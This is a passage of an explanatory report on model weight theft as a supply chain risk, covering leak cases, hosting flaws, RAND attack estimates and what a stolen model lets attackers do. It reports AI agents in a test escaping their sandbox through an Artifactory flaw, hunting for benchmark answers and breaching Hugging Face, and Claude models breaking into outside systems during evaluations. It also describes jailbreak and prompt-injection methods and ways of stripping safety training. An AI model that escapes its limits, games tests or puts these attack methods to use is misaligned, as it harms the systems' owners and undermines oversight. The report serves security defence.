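# Model Weight Theft as a Supply Chain Risk and the Controls to Require of Vendors and Partners

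## What model weights are, who holds them, and why their theft is a supply chain risk

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. In a study of how to protect them, the American research institute RAND (2024) defines weights as "the learnable parameters derived by training the model on massive data sets". A large language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many successive layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights to improve its predictions. The final weights are stored as a file.

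Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of that file, including leaks by people or companies authorised to have it. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and decides who may hold its weights, but others often have copies too. Cloud companies store the file, other companies run the model for paying users, and some buyers install it on their own machines. Theft from any of them can hurt organisations that use the model but have never had the file.

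### How large the file is

The size of the file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish either figure, so the best guide is open-weight models, which anyone can download. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes open models from closed ones by whether the public can download the weights.

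Amazon released one such model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Its 1.1 trillion weights should take up about 2.2 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the file size as 2.22 terabytes. Rounding the weights to 8 bits shrinks the file to 1.17 terabytes, and rounding them to 4 bits shrinks it to 626 gigabytes. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights in a file of 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Near the upper end, an AWS deployment reference lists Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights, at 4,892 gigabytes in 16-bit form.

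A thief needs only the smallest version of a model that still works well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card explains that the company trained K3 to run with 4-bit weights, so the compact file is the full product. On DeepSWE, a coding test, the same card reports a score of 67.5 for K3, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading closed models of that summer. So a model not far behind the best fits on a 2-terabyte portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in about 21 minutes. The closed models may well be larger, but their size is probably still measured in terabytes, which is small enough to move and big enough for an alert defender to notice. Egress limits, which cap how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights, rely on the files being this large.

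Running a stolen model is harder than stealing it. According to AWS, no single server in its standard rental service can hold the 16-bit Qwen 3.8, which needs several servers working together or one very large linked machine. An amateur who has the file may therefore be unable to use it. A company or a state can buy or rent the hardware, and K3 doesn't require anything unusual. Dell's copy of the model card lists a Dell server as compatible.

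### Why a copy works without its developer, and for good

Model weights can run without a connection to the developer. When Willison wrote about K3 on 27 July 2026, seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, most at the price Moonshot charged. To sell access this way, a provider needs the weights, the accompanying code and enough machines.

Somebody who stole a closed model would lack published code and instructions for running it. This would probably be only a modest obstacle for skilled engineers, because common file formats record the name and shape of each block of numbers, and an intruder who can copy weights from a running server can often copy the software too. The stolen weights would not give the thief the ability to build the next model. In a 2026 report on protecting that know-how, RAND contrasts weights, which a developer can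 centralise and secure, with techniques and design insights scattered across code, documents, conversations and people. Weights are therefore easier to guard than know-how, but also easier to steal all at once.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes openly released weights as impossible to recall, with built-in safeguards that users can bypass through fine-tuning (further training) or jailbreaking (prompts written to get around the model's refusals). The same is true of stolen weights. A developer can close accounts and change passwords, but it cannot delete the file from a stranger's machine or count the copies made since.

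The developer also loses every protection that sits around the model rather than inside it, such as request filters, usage logs and the power to ban a user. This happens even with lawful users. eTeknix reports that Amazon's terms for Ergo require customers who host the model themselves to evaluate and safeguard their own deployments. The developer can then rely only on the law. K3's licence, for example, requires any company that sells access to hosted models, and whose group earns more than $20 million in a year, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use. Unlike a business with a registered address, a thief has very little reason to comply.

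### The parties along the chain

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) describes the AI supply chain as the organisations, people, activities, information and resources that enable AI research, development and deployment. For weight theft, it is useful to sort these organisations by their access to the weights. A holder is any party other than the developer that stores or runs a copy of the weights. A customer is an organisation that uses the model, usually through an online service and without a copy of the weights.

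| Party | What it does | Its usual position towards the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Trains the model | Has the original and decides who else may hold a copy |
| Chip and server suppliers | Build the machines | Hold no copy, but a flaw in their hardware or firmware can open a way to one |
| Cloud host | Rents out machines and storage | Holds a copy; how far its staff can read it depends on the safeguards |
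| Inference platform | Runs the model for paying users | Holds a copy, unless the developer runs the service itself |
| On-premises customer | Runs the model on its own machines | Holds a copy |
| Evaluator | Tests the model for dangerous abilities or weaknesses | Mostly queries it; some tests require reaching or holding the weights |
| Data contractor | Writes, labels or rates training material | Queries the model at most, unless its accounts open the developer's internal systems |
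| Reseller | Sells access to someone else's service | Only queries, or passes on queries |
| Customer | Uses the model in its own work | Only queries |

Even the top row can cover several copies of a model. In *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that writes security guidance, describes a typical model as passing through initial training, fine-tuning and deployment. Different teams usually handle each stage, and the model is kept in separate storage between stages. In 2024, RAND urged developers to gather all copies on a small number of monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. It found that none of its highest-priority measures was widely used at the time.

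Chip and server suppliers belong on the list even though nobody sends them the weights, because the weights have to pass through their products to be used. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the theft of weights and the exploitation of hardware and firmware (the low-level software built into a device) among the high-impact events that an AI data centre has to plan for. Shared software poses a similar risk. RAND estimated, from expert judgement rather than measured rates, that an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine learning software, while the best-resourced state attackers would have a better than 80 percent chance. Holders tend to build on the same few software frameworks, so a flaw in one of them could expose copies of weights at many companies at once.

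Whether a third-party evaluator needs access to a model's weights depends on the test. RUSI defines third-party evaluation as an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety or security by an organisation distinct from its developer. Much of this work only requires putting questions to the model and reading its answers. Studying what happens inside the model requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal workings. The risk of theft then depends heavily on whether the evaluator logs in to the developer's machines or receives a copy of the weights to run on its own.

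Data contractors, resellers and ordinary customers do not have the weights, so they cannot leak them. They can leak other things, especially passwords and access keys, and a contractor's login to an internal system may be more useful to an attacker than the contractor's formal role suggests. A reseller that starts hosting the model itself becomes a holder of the weights, even if its contract still calls it a reseller.

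One company may also appear in several rows. Amazon trained Ergo, designs the Trainium3 chips that run it, rents out servers, and sells access to the model through Bedrock, its inference platform. So a buyer who wants to know where copies are has to ask who stores the file, who runs it, and who can log in to those machines, not just which companies are involved. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that it becomes steadily harder to decide who is responsible after a failure when so many parties are involved.

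### Two directions of risk

Supply chain risk is the chance of loss from a failure at an organisation one depends on, or at one of its suppliers. With model weights, this risk runs in two directions.

A developer that protects its own systems well can still lose its weights through a supplier or partner, for example if an administrator at a cloud host copies the file. Sherman recommends "Know Your Supplier", which means finding out who stands behind each component and whether they have the right controls in place. He wants organisations to apply it to vendors, customers and other partners, and he names weight theft among the risks it should cover. Customers belong on that list because an on-premises customer has the file and so poses the same security problem as a cloud host.

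A stolen model can also put the vendor's other customers at risk. Suppose a bank uses a closed model through an inference platform, and a thief copies the same model from a manufacturer that runs it on its own premises. Although the bank has lost no data and broken no rule, the thief can now experiment privately on the bank's model until they find inputs that make it misbehave, then try those inputs on the bank. Sherman lists understanding a model's behaviour in order to attack it as one reason for stealing AI data. The bank cannot prevent this by technical means, because it does not control the copy that leaked and may not know that the manufacturer had one. It can protect itself mainly through the questions it asks before buying and the terms it puts in the contract.

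Stolen weights can harm more than the developer's business. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, said AI security was primarily a commercial concern "until recently", before models became capable enough for misuse to matter more widely. The risk of theft applies to closed models and to private versions of open ones. An attacker who wants to probe a system built on K3 can download the model, so there is no need to steal it. But a hospital that fine-tunes K3 on its own records produces new weights that are not public and may carry traces of those records.

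Sherman thinks policymakers have swung from fixating on training data to fixating on weights. He counts weights as one of seven data components of the supply chain, alongside training data, testing data, models themselves, model architectures, and the interfaces and toolkits that connect other software to a model. His criticism of policy seems fair, and it is also a useful warning to buyers, since a supplier can guard its weights well and still leave its interfaces exposed.

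US procurement law also uses "supply chain risk" for a vendor that the government may exclude from its contracts. The Pentagon applied the label to Anthropic in 2026 under two different statutes, in a dispute that is not about stolen weights, and the courts have so far reached different results. A district judge in California held one designation unlawful in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the other on 25 September, finding that it stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

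### Theft, distillation, unauthorised use and tampering

People use "model theft" loosely for events that call for different defences. In a simple case of weight theft, an administrator at a cloud host copies the weights file to a drive and sells it. The buyer then has an exact copy of the model and runs it where the developer cannot see how it is used.

Distillation imitates a model without access to its weights. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) defines it as training a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. A rival might open thousands of ordinary accounts, send millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. The quality of the imitation depends on the effort. This can happen even if no holder of the weights does anything wrong, so requiring a cloud host to store weights more securely does not prevent it. RAND argues that technical measures alone are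 unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise the cost or lower the quality of the result.

Unauthorised use of a served model is more mundane than weight theft. For example, someone might find a customer's access key in published code and run queries at the customer's expense. The weights stay where they are, and the platform can end the misuse by cancelling the key. Cancelling a key does not stop anyone from running a stolen copy of the weights.

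In tampering, an attacker changes the weights instead of copying them. An insider at an inference platform could, for example, replace the weight file with a version retrained to approve any loan application containing a certain phrase. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that loose storage permissions or poor cryptographic signing could let an insider alter weights and compromise many downstream applications unnoticed. It adds that changing a few weights may do almost nothing, but past some threshold the model's behaviour can shift dramatically. Inspecting the weights does little to reveal tampering, because the model's knowledge is spread across all of them and nobody can tell what a particular weight is for by looking at it.

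Theft and tampering require different defences. A digital signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, reveals tampering when a holder loads the model, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying the file. Encryption and limits on who may read the file help prevent theft. Sherman regards these as established practice that carries over to AI, but sees backdoors as needing newer methods. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, for instance through its training data, and triggers later. An administrator's account often allows both theft and tampering, because permission to read the file is enough to steal it and permission to write to it is enough to corrupt it.

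## How weights leak through suppliers and partners

The clearest public cases of leaked weights involve people who already had permission to hold the file. Other incidents since 2024 began with a flaw at a host or with a contractor's login, and as far as anyone has disclosed, the intruders took something other than weights. Those incidents still matter because some of the intruders gained control of systems like those that store and run models.

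### Recipients who pass the file on

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. Researchers could apply for a copy, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Anyone it approved could download the weights and keep them. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the models. At 16 bits per weight, the four models together took up roughly 235 gigabytes. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

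Meta protected the weights mainly by choosing who received them, and that protection weakens as the list of recipients grows. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the file. The chance of no leak is about 90 percent with 20 recipients, but below 1 percent with 1,000. Meta could have avoided the problem by letting researchers run their experiments on Meta's machines, though this would have used its computing time and ruled out some of the research. Meta may not have minded the leak much, since it published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download that July.

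The French developer Mistral lost control of a model it had shared with only a few selected customers. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral offered only as a service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built on top of Llama 2. The leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a leak but doesn't prevent one.

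The customer was entitled to have the weights, so better protection of Mistral's own systems would have made no difference. Mistral could have kept the file and let the customer send queries instead. Failing that, the customer could have allowed only the software that runs the model to read the file, so that no employee acting alone could copy it. An egress limit might have missed this leak. Miqu has 70 billion weights, which take up about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and a limit designed to catch the theft of a 2-terabyte model could easily let a file that small through.

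### Flaws in shared hosting

A hosting service usually runs many customers' models on the same cluster of machines and relies on software barriers to keep the customers apart. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz tested those barriers at three services, starting each time with only an ordinary customer's access.

Wiz's researchers uploaded a model to Hugging Face with a program hidden in its file, which some older formats for storing weights allow. The program ran when the service loaded the model, and the researchers then gained wider permissions in the cluster that could have let them reach other customers' private models. At Replicate, a service that runs models for its users, a similar upload gave them access to a shared queue of requests. An attacker could have used it to read other customers' prompts and change the answers, which is serious but falls short of copying weights. The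 worst result was at SAP AI Core, SAP's service for building and running AI. The researchers started with an ordinary training job and gained administrator rights over the cluster, which put other customers' stored models and cloud passwords within reach.

All three companies fixed the flaws before Wiz published its findings, and there is no public evidence that anyone else used them. Isolation would have stopped Wiz. A host can give each customer a separate virtual machine and keep powerful credentials off any machine that runs customers' code. A newer file format called safetensors also helps, because it stores only numbers and can't carry a hidden program. It does less for a service like Replicate, whose customers upload software along with their weights.

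In May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to passwords and keys that users had stored with their hosted apps. In July 2026, intruders again got in by uploading a file that made the company's machines run their code. The intruders were AI agents, and the file this time was a dataset.

### AI agents as intruders

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing them, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an AI agent to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a program called Artifactory. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. There they searched for the benchmark's solutions and guessed that Hugging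 Face might have them.

OpenAI later published a technical report on what happened next. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. The next day, agents uploaded datasets designed to exploit the software Hugging Face uses to process uploads. The agents first obtained secrets stored on the processing machines and then ran commands on them. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control in several clusters. They ran code on 41 machines in all and downloaded four private code repositories.

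The damage to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark and a related benchmark, CyberGym. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models. One control, network restrictions, blocked the agents' attempts to connect to the platform's main production database, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*.

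The agents may have left private weights alone mainly because they had no use for them. OpenAI reports that one agent used Hugging Face's signing material to forge an access token, then downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Such a token would presumably have given access to private model repositories too, though neither company has said so. An intruder looking for weights might have done much more harm with the same access.

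According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the two paths that let datasets run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, since the agents had moved through its clusters over a weekend. Closing the two paths earlier would have stopped this attack. Processing uploads on isolated machines that hold no useful credentials would also protect against the next such flaw.

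The agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service, had left open to the public without a login, and used it to continue their attack. Hugging Face clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was not breached (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A developer that checked only Modal's security would have missed this weakness.

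OpenAI had warning signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing its research network, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took the affected copy of Artifactory offline, and it resumed the tests two days later after making repairs. The agents got out again on 8 July through a different flaw. OpenAI didn't link its models to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

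OpenAI then moved the weights of the models involved to restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. RAND had recommended in 2024 that developers keep weights in a few tightly controlled places, but OpenAI evidently still had some copies elsewhere.

An outside evaluator can cause the same kind of failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests built by one evaluation partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and didn't discover the fourth, from January, until August. Checking the connection before each test would have been much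 easier than looking for break-ins afterwards.

### From a software library to Claude Mythos

According to published accounts of the Claude Mythos incident of April 2026, outsiders used the model through a contractor's access, apparently with help from data stolen from another contractor. Some websites present the incident as a leak of the model, which is broader than what those accounts describe.

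The chain began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets software call many models in the same way. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of it, possibly through a compromised account on PyPI, the public site where Python programmers download packages. TechInformed reports that the monitoring company Datadog traced the campaign, which had several targets, from Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities, on 19 March to LiteLLM on 24 March.

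One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to help produce training data. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise, according to Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), the hacking group Lapsus$ separately claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, and reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network. The credential may have been stolen through the malicious library, but the early reports don't establish that, and Mercor had not confirmed that any data left its systems. Meta halted its work with Mercor, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*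 (2026).

Anthropic limited the April release of Mythos to a small group of companies because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Members of a private Discord group reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement. According to Bloomberg, as summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information the Mercor breach had exposed about Anthropic's past practices, and guessed where the model was.

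The article describes people using a model that was still running as a service, and nothing in it suggests that they copied the weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. Anthropic told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had detected no compromise of its own systems. It doesn't seem to have published the outcome. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argued that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so. His worry is reasonable, but he offered no evidence for it, and access to the service would not amount to weight theft.

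Mercor confirmed the link to LiteLLM, but the evidence for the link from Mercor to Mythos is weaker because it comes from Bloomberg's reporting.

Different controls would have helped at each step. A company that uses LiteLLM can stay on a version it has checked and wait some days before installing a new one, so that others have time to spot malicious code. Anthropic could have limited each contractor's account to the models it needed for its work. The service would then have refused the account even if someone guessed the location of Mythos. The same rule matters even more for storage systems that hold weights, where a correct guess could lead to the file itself.

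Mercor's role also shows that a list of who holds the weights is not enough for judging partners. Mercor had no known copy of Mythos, yet information about how Anthropic worked was apparently useful to people who wanted to access the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) takes a similarly broad view of outside evaluators, listing seven security risks that include model theft, compromised credentials and accidental exposure.

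### Insiders and physical access at a host

There seems to be no public case of a cloud host's employee copying a customer's model weights, or of a thief carrying them out of a data centre. The nearest well-documented insider case involved know-how rather than weights, and happened at Google, which is both a developer and a host. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in 2024 with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and software, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

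Pasting into a notes app works for documents but not for a terabyte of weights. A host can monitor its network and drives for a file that large, and it can require a second person's approval before anyone reads the file.

Physical access gets around many network controls. If a host encrypts its drives and keeps the keys elsewhere, a stolen drive is of little use. But encrypting the drives doesn't protect a server while it runs the model, because an ordinary server holds the decrypted weights in memory. Attackers can also plant small devices. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. It estimates that a criminal group or insider who plants portable devices of this kind has a 60 to 80 percent chance of success, and an amateur has a 20 to 40 percent chance.

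### How likely each route is

Those figures come from a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. RAND sorts them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- hard-to-get access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
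- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Two of the AI-specific vectors, distillation and model extraction, don't involve copying the file.

RAND then estimated how well five classes of attacker would do at each. An amateur has a few days and up to $1,000, and a lone professional has several weeks and up to $10,000. The third class covers criminal groups with about ten experts and $1 million, as well as insiders, who have less money but more access. A standard state operation involves about 100 people and $10 million over a year, while a top-priority one may involve 1,000 people and $1 billion over several years.

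| Attack vector | Amateur | Lone professional | Criminal group or insider | State, standard operation | State, top priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding an unknown software flaw | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Exploiting flaws in machine learning software | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
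| Compromising code that the target builds into its own | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding an extra, less secure copy | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Going through a vendor with access to information | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Bribery and cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Direct physical access | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |

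RAND counts an attack as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain, so these figures are not the chances of stealing a model. RAND also assumes that the target is an average technology company with only widely available protections, so a well-defended host should do better. However, each figure covers a single operation against a single target. A state with a 40 percent chance against each of three vendors would succeed at least once about 78 percent of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

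The numbers are rough averages of expert opinion. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on supply chain attacks, physical access and human intelligence, so the numbers are least reliable for the attacks that matter most for partners. RAND also drew its real-world evidence from attacks on digital systems in general, so a vector's inclusion in the catalogue doesn't mean anyone has used it to steal weights.

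The recent cases mostly fit the top half of the table. Exposed credentials, which RAND rated as the easiest of these routes for an amateur, helped OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face. The LiteLLM attackers compromised code that other companies build into their own software. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks fit less well, because RAND estimated how likely deliberate attacks were to succeed, and those models leaked when someone with a legitimate copy shared it. A company that used the vendor row to judge an on-premises customer would probably underestimate the risk.

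AI agents have probably made some of the 2024 estimates too low. RAND gave a lone professional a 20 to 40 percent chance of finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, yet OpenAI's agents exploited several in Artifactory within a few weeks. This suggests that money and staff are becoming a poorer guide to what an attacker can do. It doesn't show what an amateur can do today, because the agents used a large amount of computing power and the main model was never meant for release.

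The public record of actual thefts is very thin. None of the 2026 incidents described here is a confirmed theft of weights, and there seems to be no other publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights that year. This is only weak evidence that none took place. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a holder with poor logs might never notice the theft. Even a holder that noticed might tell nobody unless a law or contract required it.

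## What a theft does to customers and other partners

If someone steals a vendor's model weights, the vendor's customers will probably notice nothing at first, because the service keeps running as before. But whoever has the copy can now study, alter and run the model in private, and each of these can harm people who still use the genuine one.

### Finding attacks in private

Anyone who attacks a model through its public service has to work by trial and error. They write a prompt, see whether the model refuses, and try again, while the provider can log every attempt and close the account. An attacker who has the weights can replace some of this guessing by computing gradients, which estimate how swapping any word in a prompt for another would change the probability of a chosen answer. A program can pick promising swaps, test them, keep the best, and repeat hundreds of times. In 2023, researchers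 introduced the best-known method of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient, and found that prompts tuned on small open models also worked on some commercial chatbots of the time.

Attackers can use this method to write jailbreaks, but prompt injection is a greater threat to customers. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, document or web page, and the customer's AI agent reads and follows them.

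An attack tuned on an exact copy of a model should work about as often on the original, since the two are identical. The effect on customers who have fine-tuned the stolen model is less obvious. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Leak Away*, using eight open models and five versions of each, fine-tuned for tasks such as coding and mathematics. They tuned jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests using only the base models, then tried them on the fine-tuned versions. For comparison, they also ran other attacks, some with more access and some with less.

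| What the attacker has | Search method | Average success | Range across the eight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated models only | Plain gradient search | 13% | 1–40% |
| The base model | Plain gradient search | 22% | 9–40% |
| The base model | Tan and colleagues' method | 76% | 63–89% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | Plain gradient search | 50% | 30–70% |

With plain gradient search, an attacker who had the exact model succeeded more than twice as often as one who had only its base. Tan and colleagues' method succeeded even more often with only the base. It finds which internal changes in the base model accompany attacks that still work after fine-tuning, then searches for prompts that produce those changes. So fine-tuning a vendor's model gives a customer little protection if someone steals the original. The same paper describes a defence that reduces the transfer of attacks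 from the base to the fine-tuned model and leaves the model almost as useful. The tested models had only 7 to 13 billion weights and no provider filters, so success rates against a leading closed service would probably be lower.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may also use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones. At least for prompt injection, this seems to work poorly between unrelated models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tuned injections on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and tried the successful ones on other models. These injections worked 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger Qwen models, under 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most about 8 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A stolen closed model would therefore give an attacker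 a way to develop injections that work on that model, which free models mostly don't provide.

Stolen weights may help an attacker more by letting them test attacks in private than by giving them gradients. When Hofer and colleagues replaced gradient-guided swaps with random ones, the attack worked about as well, although both versions still used the weights to score each attempt. In another method, which doesn't need the weights, one AI model writes injections and revises them after seeing the target's replies. This method succeeded 45 percent of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24 percent for gradient search. On GPT-5 it succeeded only about 5 percent of the time, but on 30 percent of the tasks at least one of four runs worked. A thief can also run this kind of search on the stolen model for as long as they can pay for the hardware, without the provider seeing the failed attempts.

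A thief may not need a perfect copy. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) tested image classifiers that an attacker had approximately reconstructed by measuring a chip's power use. With enough measurements, attacks built on the approximate copy worked as often as those built on the exact model, and more often than those built on a separately trained look-alike.

The damage could also spread to other vendors. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study of a large public competition, found that attacks that beat well-defended models transferred to other models far more effectively than attacks that beat weak ones. An attacker who steals a well-defended model might therefore be able to use it to develop injections that also work on competitors' models. However, the contestants found their attacks without stealing any weights.

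An injection that works on the stolen model may still fail against a customer's system. The provider's filters may catch it, or the developer may have changed the model since the theft. The customer also controls what its agent is allowed to do. An assistant that can read email but not send it can't forward a client's file, even if an injection instructs it to.

### Running the model without its safeguards

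A stolen copy runs without the provider's filters, logs and bans. It keeps the training that teaches it to decline harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that less than $200 of further training cut one 70-billion-weight model's refusals to about 1 percent. The figure is old, since *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) attributes a result at that price to work on Llama 2. But Hadley adds that researchers have since removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. His organisation also tested 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. Two of them, which third parties had stripped of their safety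 training, complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Removing safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, and Hadley describes the process as uncertain for the largest models, so a thief might end up with a somewhat weaker model than the one they stole.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open models, some with these safeguards, against nine kinds of tampering and found current defences largely unsuccessful. The likely reason, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), is that the safeguards suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in the model, where fairly simple attacks can reach it. The paper also proposes a training method that makes safeguards harder to remove, so defences may improve.

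A stolen model stripped of its safeguards threatens anyone its user decides to attack, including people who aren't customers. Customers who use the model for defence face an additional risk. If a company uses it to screen incoming email for fraud, a thief can rewrite a fraudulent message until the stolen copy lets it through, then send it. Likewise, if a company uses the model to review its code, a thief can learn which kinds of flaw it tends to miss. A second check that doesn't depend on the same model would catch some of the messages and flaws that the model misses.

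### Recovering training data

Models memorise some of their training data, so stolen weights can expose it. How much this matters to a customer depends on whether the model was trained on that customer's data.

A customer who only sends queries to a shared model has no data in the stolen file unless the developer trained on those queries. The people at risk are those whose details were in the original training data. How much a thief could recover is hard to measure. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) points out that most leading developers don't release their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a model is repeating something real. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that the chat versions of LLaMA-2 leaked much less training data than the base versions, and that further training for mathematics or programming had no consistent effect.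 The lower rate for chat versions may not hold against a determined thief. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) describes attacks that push a chat model out of its usual answering style and raise leakage by orders of magnitude.

Customers that fine-tune a model on their own records are the most exposed. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) planted sensitive details in fine-tuning data and tried to recover them from the models. The test on a LLaMA model with about 1 billion weights recovered 16.4 percent of the details that appeared five times, 64.4 percent of those that appeared ten times and 94.7 percent of those that appeared twenty times, but few of the rarer ones. Results varied widely between models, and the test recovered most of the planted details from Gemma-3 only when they were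 repeated fifty times.

An account number in the header of every letter to a client could easily appear twenty times in a company's files. Removing duplicates and personal details before training should therefore help, although *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs* cites attacks that reconstruct the deleted details from the surrounding text. The percentages come from a very small model and may not hold for larger ones.

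Many of these extractions need only prompts, so an employee with ordinary access could try them without stealing anything. Stealing the weights still helps, first because it lets outsiders query a private fine-tuned model that usually only the customer's own staff can use. Second, a thief who also has the base model can compare the two. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) used differences in the two models' behaviour and confidence to recover fine-tuning data, and consistently did better than existing methods. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, notes that research of this kind often assumes the attacker has both sets of weights. If a hospital fine-tunes Kimi K3 on patient records, an attacker needs to steal only the fine-tuned weights, because anyone can download K3.

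### Altered copies that pass as genuine

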